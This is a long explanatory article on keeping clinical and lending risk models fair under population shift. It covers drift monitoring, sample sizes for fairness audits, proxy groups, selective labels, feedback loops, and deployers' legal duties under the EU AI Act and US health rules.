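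### Why no test can find a pure concept shift

Suppose each income group has 1,000 patients. In each group, 200 have a predicted risk of 40% and get a call, and the other 800 have a predicted risk of 10% and don't. These predictions are correct in 2019. Later a pharmacy closes in the poorer part of town, and the true risk for low-income patients with a 10% prediction rises to 30%, though their charts look the same as before.

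| Low-income patients | No change | After the pharmacy closes |
|---|---|---|
| Score 40% / score 10% | 200 / 800 | 200 / 800 |
| Flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Return | 80 + 80 = 160 | 80 + 240 = 320 |
| TPR | 50% | 25% |

The other group's TPR is still 50%, so a gap of 25 points has opened. Any test on unlabelled data uses only charts, groups, scores and flags to decide whether to raise an alarm. These have the same distribution in both columns, so the chance of an alarm is also the same. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will therefore detect this shift 5% of the time, however many patients the hospital has. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) states a similar theorem for models that rank company shares, that under a strict concept shift no statistic based only on the scores does better than chance.

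Solozobov ran four common monitors on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. When he altered only the relation between features and default, the monitors' readings did not change at all, and could not have, because none of the monitors uses outcomes. He also lists disagreement between models as a possible sign of concept drift, but two fixed models will disagree just as often if the features haven't changed.

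Monitors of unlabelled data can also raise alarms when the scores are still right. One popular monitor, the population stability index, sums (q − p) × ln(q/p) over score bands, where p and q are a band's old and new shares of people. Many firms treat a value above 0.2 as drift. In the group of 300, the index is 0.46 when more high-risk people join, although every score is still right. It is only 0.008 under the prevalence shift, which makes the scores too low, and zero when the extra cases arise at random.

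The practical solution is to get some outcomes sooner. A hospital can count returns within seven days, and a lender can count missed first payments. These early outcomes can reveal a concept shift if they change along with the later ones.

### Watching the gaps once outcomes arrive

When outcomes do arrive, staff can measure the gap in each batch of patients. Amazon's monitoring tool, SageMaker Clarify, judges each batch separately and alerts when its confidence interval falls outside an allowed range, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). A small but lasting change can stay within that range for a long time. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the excesses instead:

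Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + gap in batch t − usual gap − allowance)

Suppose the usual gap is 5 points, the allowance is half a point and the alarm limit is 15. If the gap rises to 9 points, each batch adds 3.5 to the total, and the alarm goes off at the fifth batch.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested such charts on synthetic patients with 16 diseases. They compared people on Medicaid or without insurance with people who had commercial insurance, in batches of 1,200, and made the model worse for the first group from batch 20. They set the alarm limit at 4, 6 or 8 times the standard deviation of the gap in eight earlier batches:

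| Alarm limit | Shifts detected | Average delay, in batches | False alarms | Batches between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 | 11 | 52 |

With a delay of 2.5 batches, the hospital scores about 3,000 patients with the worse model before anyone knows. The averages leave out the shifts that the chart never detected, so they make a high limit look better than it is. The simulated change was also drastic, progressively lowering the scores of disadvantaged patients who had the disease by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real drift would usually be harder to detect.

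Roy and colleagues used three simulated cohorts for each disease. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The cohort with most of the missed shifts had the noisiest earlier batches, which gave it the highest alarm limits. Having only eight batches may be part of the problem, because a standard deviation estimated from eight values is typically off by about a quarter. A hospital should set the limit on its own patients, over a longer quiet period, rather than copy one from elsewhere.

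### How many outcomes does it take?

Only people who have the outcome count towards a true positive rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap d between rates p₁ and p₂, with a 5% false alarm rate, a hospital needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / d²

returning patients in each group. For rates of 60% and 55%, that is about 1,500 per group. If 10% of a group's patients return, the hospital needs 15,000 patients from that group.

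The 2026 hospital has 2,000 patients a year. At the 2019 return rates, 320 low-income patients and 40 others return. Having many more low-income patients reduces the number it needs from the smaller group, but not by enough:

| Gap in TPR | Returning patients needed per group, if equal in size | Needed from the smaller group here | Years to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points (60% and 55%) | 1,530 | 870 | 22 |
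| 10 points (60% and 50%) | 385 | 220 | 5.5 |
| 20 points (60% and 40%) | 94 | 53 | 1.3 |

These figures are for a single comparison at the end. Checking every month or comparing many groups takes more data for the same false alarm rate. If only 40 patients return each year, no choice of chart can make up for the shortage of data.

Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the smallest detectable gap next to each measured one. In their synthetic data, the largest gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had about 30 people with the outcome, so the audit could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more. Twelve of the 15 attributes they tested had this problem.

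Checking a rate against a fixed limit can take fewer labelled cases, provided the real rate isn't close to the limit. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that must show that at most 10% of the predictions it acts on are wrong. If the real error rate is 5%, it needs 179 labelled cases for an 80% chance of passing. Certifying 50 groups at once takes 450 cases in each group, or 13,407 if the real error rate is 9%.

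Small hospitals could pool their data. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, suggest using the networks through which American hospitals already exchange records. Pooling would give them enough data sooner, but it could hide a shift that affects only one hospital.

### When the model changes the outcomes

When phone calls prevent returns, a good model seems to overestimate risk, as with the home visits discussed earlier. The calls can also create an apparent fairness gap. In the 2019 data, the model caught 60% of returning patients in each group. Suppose the calls prevent a quarter of the returns among flagged better-off patients and none among flagged low-income patients, who can't get time off work for an appointment. Of every 100 better-off patients who would have returned without the calls, 45 flagged and 40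 unflagged patients still return, so the group's measured TPR falls to 53%. An audit would conclude that the model had become worse for better-off patients, although the drop occurs because the calls helped them.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated this problem for a readmission model in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023). A CUSUM chart that ignored follow-up care was the fastest to detect some shifts and among the slowest to detect others. The most sensitive of the corrected charts tested for subgroups whose predicted risks were more extreme than their actual readmission rates, given the follow-up each patient received. This chart doesn't require the hospital to assign follow-up at random, but like Neher and Wolfson's adjustment for treatment, it assumes that the records include everything relevant that influenced the doctors'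 choice.

### When nobody recorded the group

All of this assumes that the hospital knows who belongs to which group, but the law or missing records may prevent that. Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, propose two methods for covariate shift:

- If only the source records include the group, start from the usual importance weights and change them as little as possible until the weighted prevalence is nearly equal across groups. Then train on the weighted records.
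- If only the target records include the group, train a model, measure the gap in average scores on the target, adjust the weights of the source records to reduce it, and repeat.

They tested both on American health costs, moving from people with incomes below the median to people above it, and on mobile-phone loans, moving from one East African country to another. The gaps are the largest difference between any two groups in the share above the threshold, in percentage points:

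| | Health costs: AUC | Health costs: gap | Loans: AUC | Loans: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.799 | 30.2 | 0.642 | 8.1 |
| Importance weights only | 0.786 | 21.1 | 0.639 | 7.2 |
| Group known in source | 0.788 | 14.3 | 0.630 | 3.3 |
| Group known in target | 0.708 | 3.4 | 0.639 | 4.4 |

Both methods are designed for demographic parity or something close to it, not equal opportunity. In the health data, the actual rate of high spending differed by up to 35 percentage points between groups, so scores with nearly equal group averages can't also be calibrated within each group.

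If neither dataset records group membership, institutions often guess it, for example from names and addresses. Suppose 20% of returning patients belong to a minority with a TPR of 50%, and the TPR for everyone else is 70%. The guess is right for 80% of the minority and 95% of the rest, or 92% of these patients overall. One in five patients in the guessed minority then belongs to the majority, and the measured TPR gap is 15 points instead of 20. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds similar shrinkage in audits that use guessed race as a category, even when the guesses are accurate overall.

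The distortion can be worse if wrong guesses are related to the scores. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) gives counterexamples in which a model is fair to the guessed groups but unfair to the real ones. For calibration, *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) derives upper bounds on the error in the real groups. An institution can compute these bounds from the guessed groups and lower them by adjusting the model. A population shift can also make the guesses less accurate, since a postcode that indicated low income in 2019 may no longer do so in 2026.

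### Choosing a repair

Before repairing a model, staff should check whether they are still using it on the same kind of patient. Davis, Walsh and Matheny describe a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts. For a year, about one in 19 flagged patients had the outcome. In February 2021 the figure fell abruptly to about one in 136 because the hospital had started applying the model to a much broader population. Among the original kind of patient, it was still one in 22, so the model needed little repair for them.

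If the change is real, the possible repairs need very different amounts of data:

| Repair | Data needed from the target | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New thresholds for demographic parity | Features and groups | Can widen the other gaps |
| New thresholds for equal opportunity | Outcomes, with hundreds of positives per group | Leave the ranking within each group as it was |
| Recalibration by Bayes' rule | Features and groups | Correct only for a within-group prevalence shift |
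| Recalibration on outcomes | About 1,500 outcomes per group to find a 20% rate to within 2 points | Can widen gaps in error rates |
| Retraining | Usually many more outcomes | Can overfit, especially in small hospitals |
| Withdrawal | None | Staff need another way to decide |

New thresholds and recalibration solve different problems. In 48 synthetic runs by Roy and colleagues, setting new thresholds for each group reduced the equalized odds gap every time, from 51 points to 22 on average. Recalibrating each group's scores improved calibration in 33 runs, but it reduced the equalized odds gap in 19 and widened it in 28. A hospital that phones every patient whose score is above a threshold should consider new thresholds first, while one that uses the scores as probabilities should recalibrate. Correcting everyone's scores together is riskier, as the mixed results for the veterans showed.

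Retraining is the only repair in the table that can fix a changed ranking, like the one among young people in Chicago. But Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that it discards what the old model had learned and may do no better than recalibration. They also warn that a model retrained on outcomes it has influenced may lose useful signals. If phone calls have kept heart failure patients out of hospital, the new model could rate those patients as low risk, and the calls could stop as a result.

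Some licences forbid a hospital from recalibrating or retraining a model it bought. The hospital can still change its own thresholds, ask the vendor for an update, or stop using the model. Stopping requires neither outcomes nor an assumption about the kind of shift, so the hospital can do it even for a small group whose outcomes will take years to collect.

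## Which deployment questions remain unanswered?

A hospital would rather know before deployment that a model will stay fair than repair it afterwards. The main theoretical results offer it the following:

| Result | What it assumes | What the hospital supplies | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic shift | The data within each group stay the same | A fixed threshold | No gap between those groups changes |
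| Within-group prevalence shift (Asiaee and Aryan) | People with the same outcome and group look the same as before | A fixed threshold | The equalized odds gap does not change |
| Universal adaptability (Kim and colleagues) | P(Y ∣ X) stays fixed, and the shift is close to a chosen class | The class of possible shifts | The average predicted risk is nearly as accurate as an estimate made for the target |
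| Bounded shift (Chen and colleagues) | A covariate or prevalence shift of limited size | A budget for each group | An upper limit on an existing model's gap |
| Robust training (Rezaei and colleagues) | Covariate shift | Target records without outcomes, and importance weights | Fairness under a worst-case guess at the outcomes |
| Shifty (Giguere and colleagues) | The data within each changing group stay the same | A range for each group's share | A probability of at most δ of releasing an unfair model |
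| Fair training on skewed data (Maity and colleagues) | The average loss in each subpopulation stays fixed, and the best target model is fair | A fairness constraint | The best model for the target, if the shift does not change which fair model is best |

Each guarantee holds only if the condition in the second column is true of the hospital's future patients, and the hospital has to supply what the third column lists before it knows those patients' outcomes. The results also don't show how to handle outcomes that go unobserved because of someone's decision, and none of them sets an upper limit on the number of people harmed.

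### Who sets the budget?

People who agree on the mathematics of a bound can still disagree about how much shift to allow for. In the earlier example, a hospital with a demographic parity gap of 4 points and a limit of 10 could tolerate changes in its two groups' prevalences that added up to 15 points. The model passes if the vendor allows for a 5-point change in each group, but fails if the hospital's doctors think prevalence could change by 10 points in each.

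The vendor has an interest in a small budget, and so do hospital managers who have already paid for the model. None of the results in the table includes a procedure for settling disputes over the budget. It would help if someone with no stake in the purchase set the budget before anyone calculated the bound, starting from the largest changes in the hospital's past records. But past records can mislead. A court that set its budget during a stable decade could have been badly wrong about young people in Chicago, whose arrests fell by almost half between two cohorts.

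### What if several kinds of shift occur together?

None of the well-documented shifts in hospitals and courts was purely demographic or purely a change in prevalence. Some mixed shifts cause no extra difficulty. A covariate shift combined with a change in group shares is still a covariate shift, and a prevalence shift combined with a change in group shares still preserves equalized odds.

A covariate shift and a prevalence shift can happen together, for example if a hospital starts to admit milder cases while an infection that used to cause readmissions dies out. Chen and colleagues warn that a hospital can't simply combine their bounds for each shift, because it would also need to know about the population between the two shifts.

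A covariate shift can cause a prevalence shift. In a group of 300 people, the model initially flags the 200 people with a 40% risk but not the 100 with a 10% risk. If a covariate shift reverses these two counts, the expected prevalence falls from 30% to 20%.

| | Start | After the covariate shift | After the prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| TPR − FPR | 32 points | 42 points | 42 points |
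| Flagging rate | 66.7% | 33.3% | 29.2% |

The variance of the density ratio in the first step is 0.5, so the covariate-shift bound on the change in the flagging rate is 33.3 points. For the second step, the hospital has only its original TPR and FPR, which give a change of 3.2 points when prevalence changes by 10 points. These add up to 36.5 points, but the flagging rate fell by 37.5. The sum is too small because the first shift raised TPR − FPR, which increased the effect of the second. If both changes happened gradually over the same years, the population in the middle column never existed, so the hospital has no records of it.

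For demographic parity, the hospital can avoid this problem by applying the density-ratio bound to the whole change at once, since that bound doesn't involve outcomes. Equal opportunity has no such shortcut. The closest is the certificate from Kang and colleagues, which allows the subpopulation shares and the features within each subpopulation to change together. But it limits the average error instead of the equal opportunity gap, and it applies only to populations in which every group has the same prevalence.

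### What about new groups and small intersections?

Barrainkua and colleagues note that refugees and internal migrants have changed the European Union's population considerably in recent years. A hospital may have no past patients from a newly arrived group. Its data then can't rule out any true positive rate for that group, from 0 to 100%, and it can't use methods that divide by the group's old share, which is zero.

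Universal adaptability could still cover the newcomers if the hospital has treated other people with the same charts and the same risks. This is doubtful for people who arrive without medical records. A chart with no earlier illnesses suggests good health in a long-standing patient, but in a newcomer it may only mean that the records are in another country.

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 papers and found 63 fairness metrics, 61 of which compare groups. Fairness assessments often define groups by one attribute at a time, so they can miss a disadvantage that affects a small intersection of groups, such as 80-year-old Black women, but not older people, Black people or women in general.

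Suppose the hospital wants to check every combination of two sexes, five racial groups, four age bands and two income groups, which makes 80 combinations. If it has 2,000 patients a year and 18% return, the average combination has 25 patients a year, four or five of whom return. If the model flags three out of five returning patients, the 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Detecting a 10-point gap between two combinations of average size takes about 385 returning patients in each, or about 85 years of data.

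Multicalibration is the closest existing result for small intersectional subgroups. It covers large numbers of overlapping subgroups but allows larger errors in smaller ones. A statistician could also estimate the rate for older Black women from the separate rates for older people, Black people and women, but that assumes the combination has no effect of its own, which the audit should test. Matos and colleagues note that papers rarely give confidence intervals for fairness metrics, so readers often can't tell whether a result shows that a model is fair or is too imprecise to show either way.

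### What if outcomes are hidden by the decision?

A court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it grants bail, just as a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels, and waiting longer doesn't reveal the missing ones.

Suppose 40 released defendants in one group reoffended, and the model had flagged 20 of them. The true positive rate appears to be 50%. The court also detained 80 people from this group, of whom the model had flagged 60. If all 60 flagged detainees would have reoffended and the 20 unflagged detainees would not, the true positive rate is 80/100, or 80%. If only the 20 unflagged detainees would have reoffended, it is 20/60, or 33%. The true positive rates of two groups with these figures could therefore differ by up to 47 points in either direction.

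Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the judge chose whom to release. If the judge used only recorded features, and released at least some defendants with each combination of those features, then released and detained defendants with the same features have the same risk. The problem is then ordinary covariate shift, which Liu and Ziebart's robust classifier was designed to handle.

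Judges also see things that nobody records. Imagine 100 defendants with identical records. Fifty have family in the courtroom and a 10% risk of reoffending, and the other 50 have no family there and a 50% risk. The judge releases everyone with family present and 10 of the others. Of these 60, 10 reoffend, so a model trained on the released defendants gives everyone with this record a score of 17%, although the average risk for all 100 is 30%. Importance weighting can't correct this, because all 100 records are the same. If the court then releases everyone who scores below 20%, it will release all 100, and 30 will reoffend. If the judge used unrecorded information for only one group, the score would be too low for that group alone.

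Blum and Stangl's recovery theorem allows for missing outcomes, but it assumes that a group's positive cases are missing at random. This assumption fails when a judge detains the people who seem most dangerous, because the positive cases this removes are not a random sample.

A lender can observe some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and accepting the extra losses. It could then estimate true positive rates by weighting the sample to represent all such applicants. A court can hardly release defendants at random, but it could use differences in how readily judges release people. More outcomes are observed when judges are more lenient, but the court would have to assume that the judges see similar defendants.

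### What if people react to the model?

Using a model can change people's behaviour or outcomes, which researchers call performative prediction. Chen and colleagues designed their bounds to allow for this, provided the shift is of the assumed kind and stays within the budget. They mention loan applicants who change their features to suit a lender's rule and people who stop applying.

When applicants respond to a risk model, the effect on fairness depends on whether their actual risk changes or only their records do. Suppose a lender approves 1,000 applicants with a 10% risk of default, and another 100 with a 30% risk narrowly miss approval. Those 100 then reduce the debt on their records and get approved. If their finances have improved and their risk is now 10%, the default rate among approved applicants stays at 10%. If they have only moved the debt to a relative's card, the rate rises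 to 130/1,100, or 11.8%. If only applicants who can afford a financial adviser learn to move debt this way, the scores will understate their risk but remain accurate for other applicants.

Chen and colleagues' example assumes that a change in features can reflect a real change in the applicant, which keeps P(Y ∣ X, A) fixed. New applications look the same whether or not the change is real, so the lender can't tell from unlabelled data whether their bound applies.

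A model can also change which outcomes get recorded. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups break their release conditions. A court uses the model's risk scores to decide whom to supervise closely, and it selects half of the first group and a quarter of the second. Officers notice 80% of breaches under close supervision and 40% otherwise. The court then records breaches for 12% of the first group and 10% of the second. A model retrained on these records would rate the first group as riskier, and the court might closely supervise even more of its members.

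Existing results partly address the feedback that a deployed model creates. Chen and colleagues' prevalence bound can cover one round of feedback at a time, but it requires knowing the size of the change. Feng and colleagues' monitoring charts adjust for care that patients receive because of the model, but they detect a problem only after it has affected patients.

It is also unclear how large a shift to allow for when applicants alter their records in response to a model, because the size of the shift depends on the model. A threshold in the middle of the applicants' scores gives far more people a reason to alter their records than one near the top. A lender therefore can't fairly compare two models by allowing for the same size of shift in both.

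### Does an unchanged gap mean unchanged harm?

A fairness gap between two groups doesn't depend on their sizes, but the number of people harmed does. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients a year, and its model misses a larger share of returning patients in one group than in the rest:

| Group's share of patients | Prevalence in the group | Returning patients | Gap in missed cases | Extra patients missed |
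|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20% | 80 | 10 points | 8 |
| 20% | 20% | 400 | 10 points | 40 |
| 20% | 30% | 600 | 10 points | 60 |
| 4% | 20% | 80 | 30 points | 24 |

When the group grows from 4% to 20% of patients, the same 10-point equal opportunity gap harms five times as many people, and the number of patients missed because of it rises from 8 to 40 a year. A theorem that guarantees an unchanged gap after a demographic shift is correct here, but a hospital that relied on it would overlook this increase. If prevalence in the group also rises to 30%, the number reaches 60 with the gap still at 10 points.

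Counts alone would also be a poor guide, because a hospital that acted only on them could neglect small groups indefinitely. In the last row, a small group has a gap three times as large as the one in the second row, yet fewer extra patients are missed. The chance of being missed matters to an individual patient, and it doesn't depend on the group's size. The hospital should report both the gap and the number of extra patients missed.

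Neither figure shows whether the phone calls do more good than harm. Matos and colleagues found just one metric of clinical utility among the 63, subgroup net benefit, which THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2025) explains for a general audience. For each group,

net benefit = TPR × prevalence − FPR × (1 − prevalence) × w

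where w is the odds at the decision threshold. If a call is worth making at a risk of 20%, w is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so four unnecessary calls cancel out one useful one.

In the running example, the true positive rate is 60% and the false positive rate is 20% in both income groups, so equalized odds holds. The net benefit is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.08 for low-income patients and 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.015 for the others. Net benefit per patient is therefore about five times as high in the low-income group. Matos and colleagues expect lower net benefit where prevalence is lower, so such a difference isn't necessarily unfair. But a shift in prevalence can change how much each group gains from the model without affecting equalized odds.

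The review also advises against using equalized odds as a single metric, because it combines two kinds of error and is hard to interpret, but the review accepts reporting the two rates together. Much of the theory about population shift therefore concerns a measure that clinical researchers are now advised not to rely on. None of the results in the table covers net benefit.

### At what gap should a hospital withdraw a model?

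No theorem can answer this, because the answer depends on what happens to patients without the model. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US discrimination law, treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. The running example passes, since its selection rate of 24% for one group is 86% of the other's 28%, yet its predictive parity gap is 18 points. Matos and colleagues note that the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to capture the law it comes from.

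They also argue that whether a performance gap between groups is acceptable depends on how well the model performs in each group. An AUC of 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in another may be tolerable, while 0.70 and 0.60 may not be, although the gap is 0.10 both times. They favour setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group over insisting on equality.

A net benefit of zero is a natural minimum for using the model in any group. For the better-off patients in the running example, net benefit falls below zero once the false positive rate passes about 27%. Beyond that point, the hospital would do better not to use the model for them, whatever the gap between groups. If net benefit is above zero in every group, withdrawing the model because of a gap would take a benefit away from all of them.

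This is a strong argument against automatic withdrawal, but a hospital that requires only a minimum benefit for each group might keep a model for years that helps one group a lot and another barely at all. Matos and colleagues warn that the groups that benefit least at the start may be the first to lose out as the model ages. A hospital could reasonably withdraw a model when any group's benefit falls below a minimum, and separately require an attempt at repair when the gap between groups exceeds a set limit.

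Whichever rule the hospital chooses, the data will be noisy. With 320 returning patients in one group and 40 in the other, the measured gap in true positive rates has a standard error of about 8 points. Suppose the rule is to withdraw the model if the gap exceeds 10 points in a year. A model that catches 60% of returning patients in both groups would have a 22% chance of being withdrawn each year. A model with a real gap of 20 points would have an 11% chance of staying in use each year.

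It is also unclear who should set the limit on the fairness gap between groups. The vendor knows the model, the hospital's staff know the patients, and the patients bear the consequences. The fairness theorems take the limit as given, so they can't be used to settle who should set it.

### What does the law ask of deployers?

In the European Union, the main duties come from the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 26*, the official online text of the deployers' duties, requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to:

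- ensure that input data under its control are relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose
- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions
- suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if there is reason to think that it presents a risk

The article doesn't specify a fairness measure, a tolerable gap or a sample size. Financial institutions count as meeting the monitoring duty if they follow the governance rules of financial services law. Deployers must keep automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. A lender whose borrowers can take up to three years to default would need to keep the scores for far longer than six months to check them against outcomes.

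These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the earlier date covers credit assessment and law enforcement, and the later one covers medical devices. A hospital's readmission model would fall under the later date if it counts as a medical device.

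The Act's high-risk duties leave a gap for older systems. They apply to a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A change in the population doesn't count as a change in design, so a private lender could keep using an unchanged 2026 model on very different applicants without coming under these duties, though ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

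The same regulation makes audits easier. Its Article 4a lets deployers process sensitive data, such as records of race, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. It specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, the feedback problem described above. But the article does not require deployers to look for bias. They must also delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, so repeated audits over many years will need careful planning.

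In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including those run by hospitals. Its regulation on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits discrimination through such tools by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, according to the text reproduced as of February 2026 in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*. Hospitals also have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these attributes, and must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

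A federal court struck down parts of the wider rule in October 2025, but only where they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A June notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include 92.210, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

The US health department, HHS, does not prescribe the steps a hospital must take to identify risks. *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a guide from the law firm McDermott, notes that HHS also doesn't specify how often a hospital must assess a tool for bias. A yearly check and a single check at purchase might both count as reasonable.

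The rule also covers fewer cases than the theory does. Its list doesn't include income, so it doesn't protect the two groups in the running example on that basis. The duty to identify risks doesn't cover tools whose inputs don't measure any listed attribute, although the general prohibition still applies to them. Yet such a model can become unfair between men and women as easily as any other, and a demographic shift can change the risks it should predict.

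Hospitals may also get less information from vendors. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposed rule from ASTP/ONC, the US office for health information technology, would remove the requirement for AI "model cards" from the office's certification programme. A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model. Without one, a hospital would find it harder to compare its own patients with the source population.

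### Is local testing a better use of the effort?

Hospitals have good reason to ignore most transfer guarantees and test the model locally. A hospital can run a model silently for several months, compare its scores with its own patients' outcomes, and keep checking after staff begin to act on the scores. This doesn't require an assumption about the kind of shift. Field evidence also favours local testing. None of the five well-documented shifts met Shifty's assumption, and correcting a model to satisfy equalized odds in general intensive care made it less fair in cardiac units. Any hospital with outcomes from its cardiac patients could have discovered that. European and US rules also call for monitoring or reasonable efforts from deployers, not proofs.

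Barrainkua and colleagues take the opposite view, that safe deployment requires robust fairness guarantees. The best argument for this view is that local testing also relies on assumptions. Applying test results from this year's patients to next year's assumes that little will change. A silent run can't show what happens once the phone calls begin to affect outcomes. For a lender, monitoring may reveal a problem only after several years of unfair decisions.

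A bound can help a hospital decide how long a local test remains valid. Suppose the test finds a demographic parity gap of 4 points, the limit is 10, and TPR − FPR is 0.4 in both groups. If past records suggest that prevalence changes by at most 2 points a year in each group, the gap can grow by at most 1.6 points a year under a within-group prevalence shift. The hospital should repeat the test within about three and a half years, or sooner if prevalence changes faster than expected.

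For most hospitals, local testing should come first because it can reveal problems that no theorem covers and provides the figures needed to calculate the theoretical bounds. Neither testing nor the bounds help much with a group that has only 40 returning patients a year. Testing for a 10-point gap would take more than five years, and the hospital would need the same scarce outcome data to check a theorem's assumptions.
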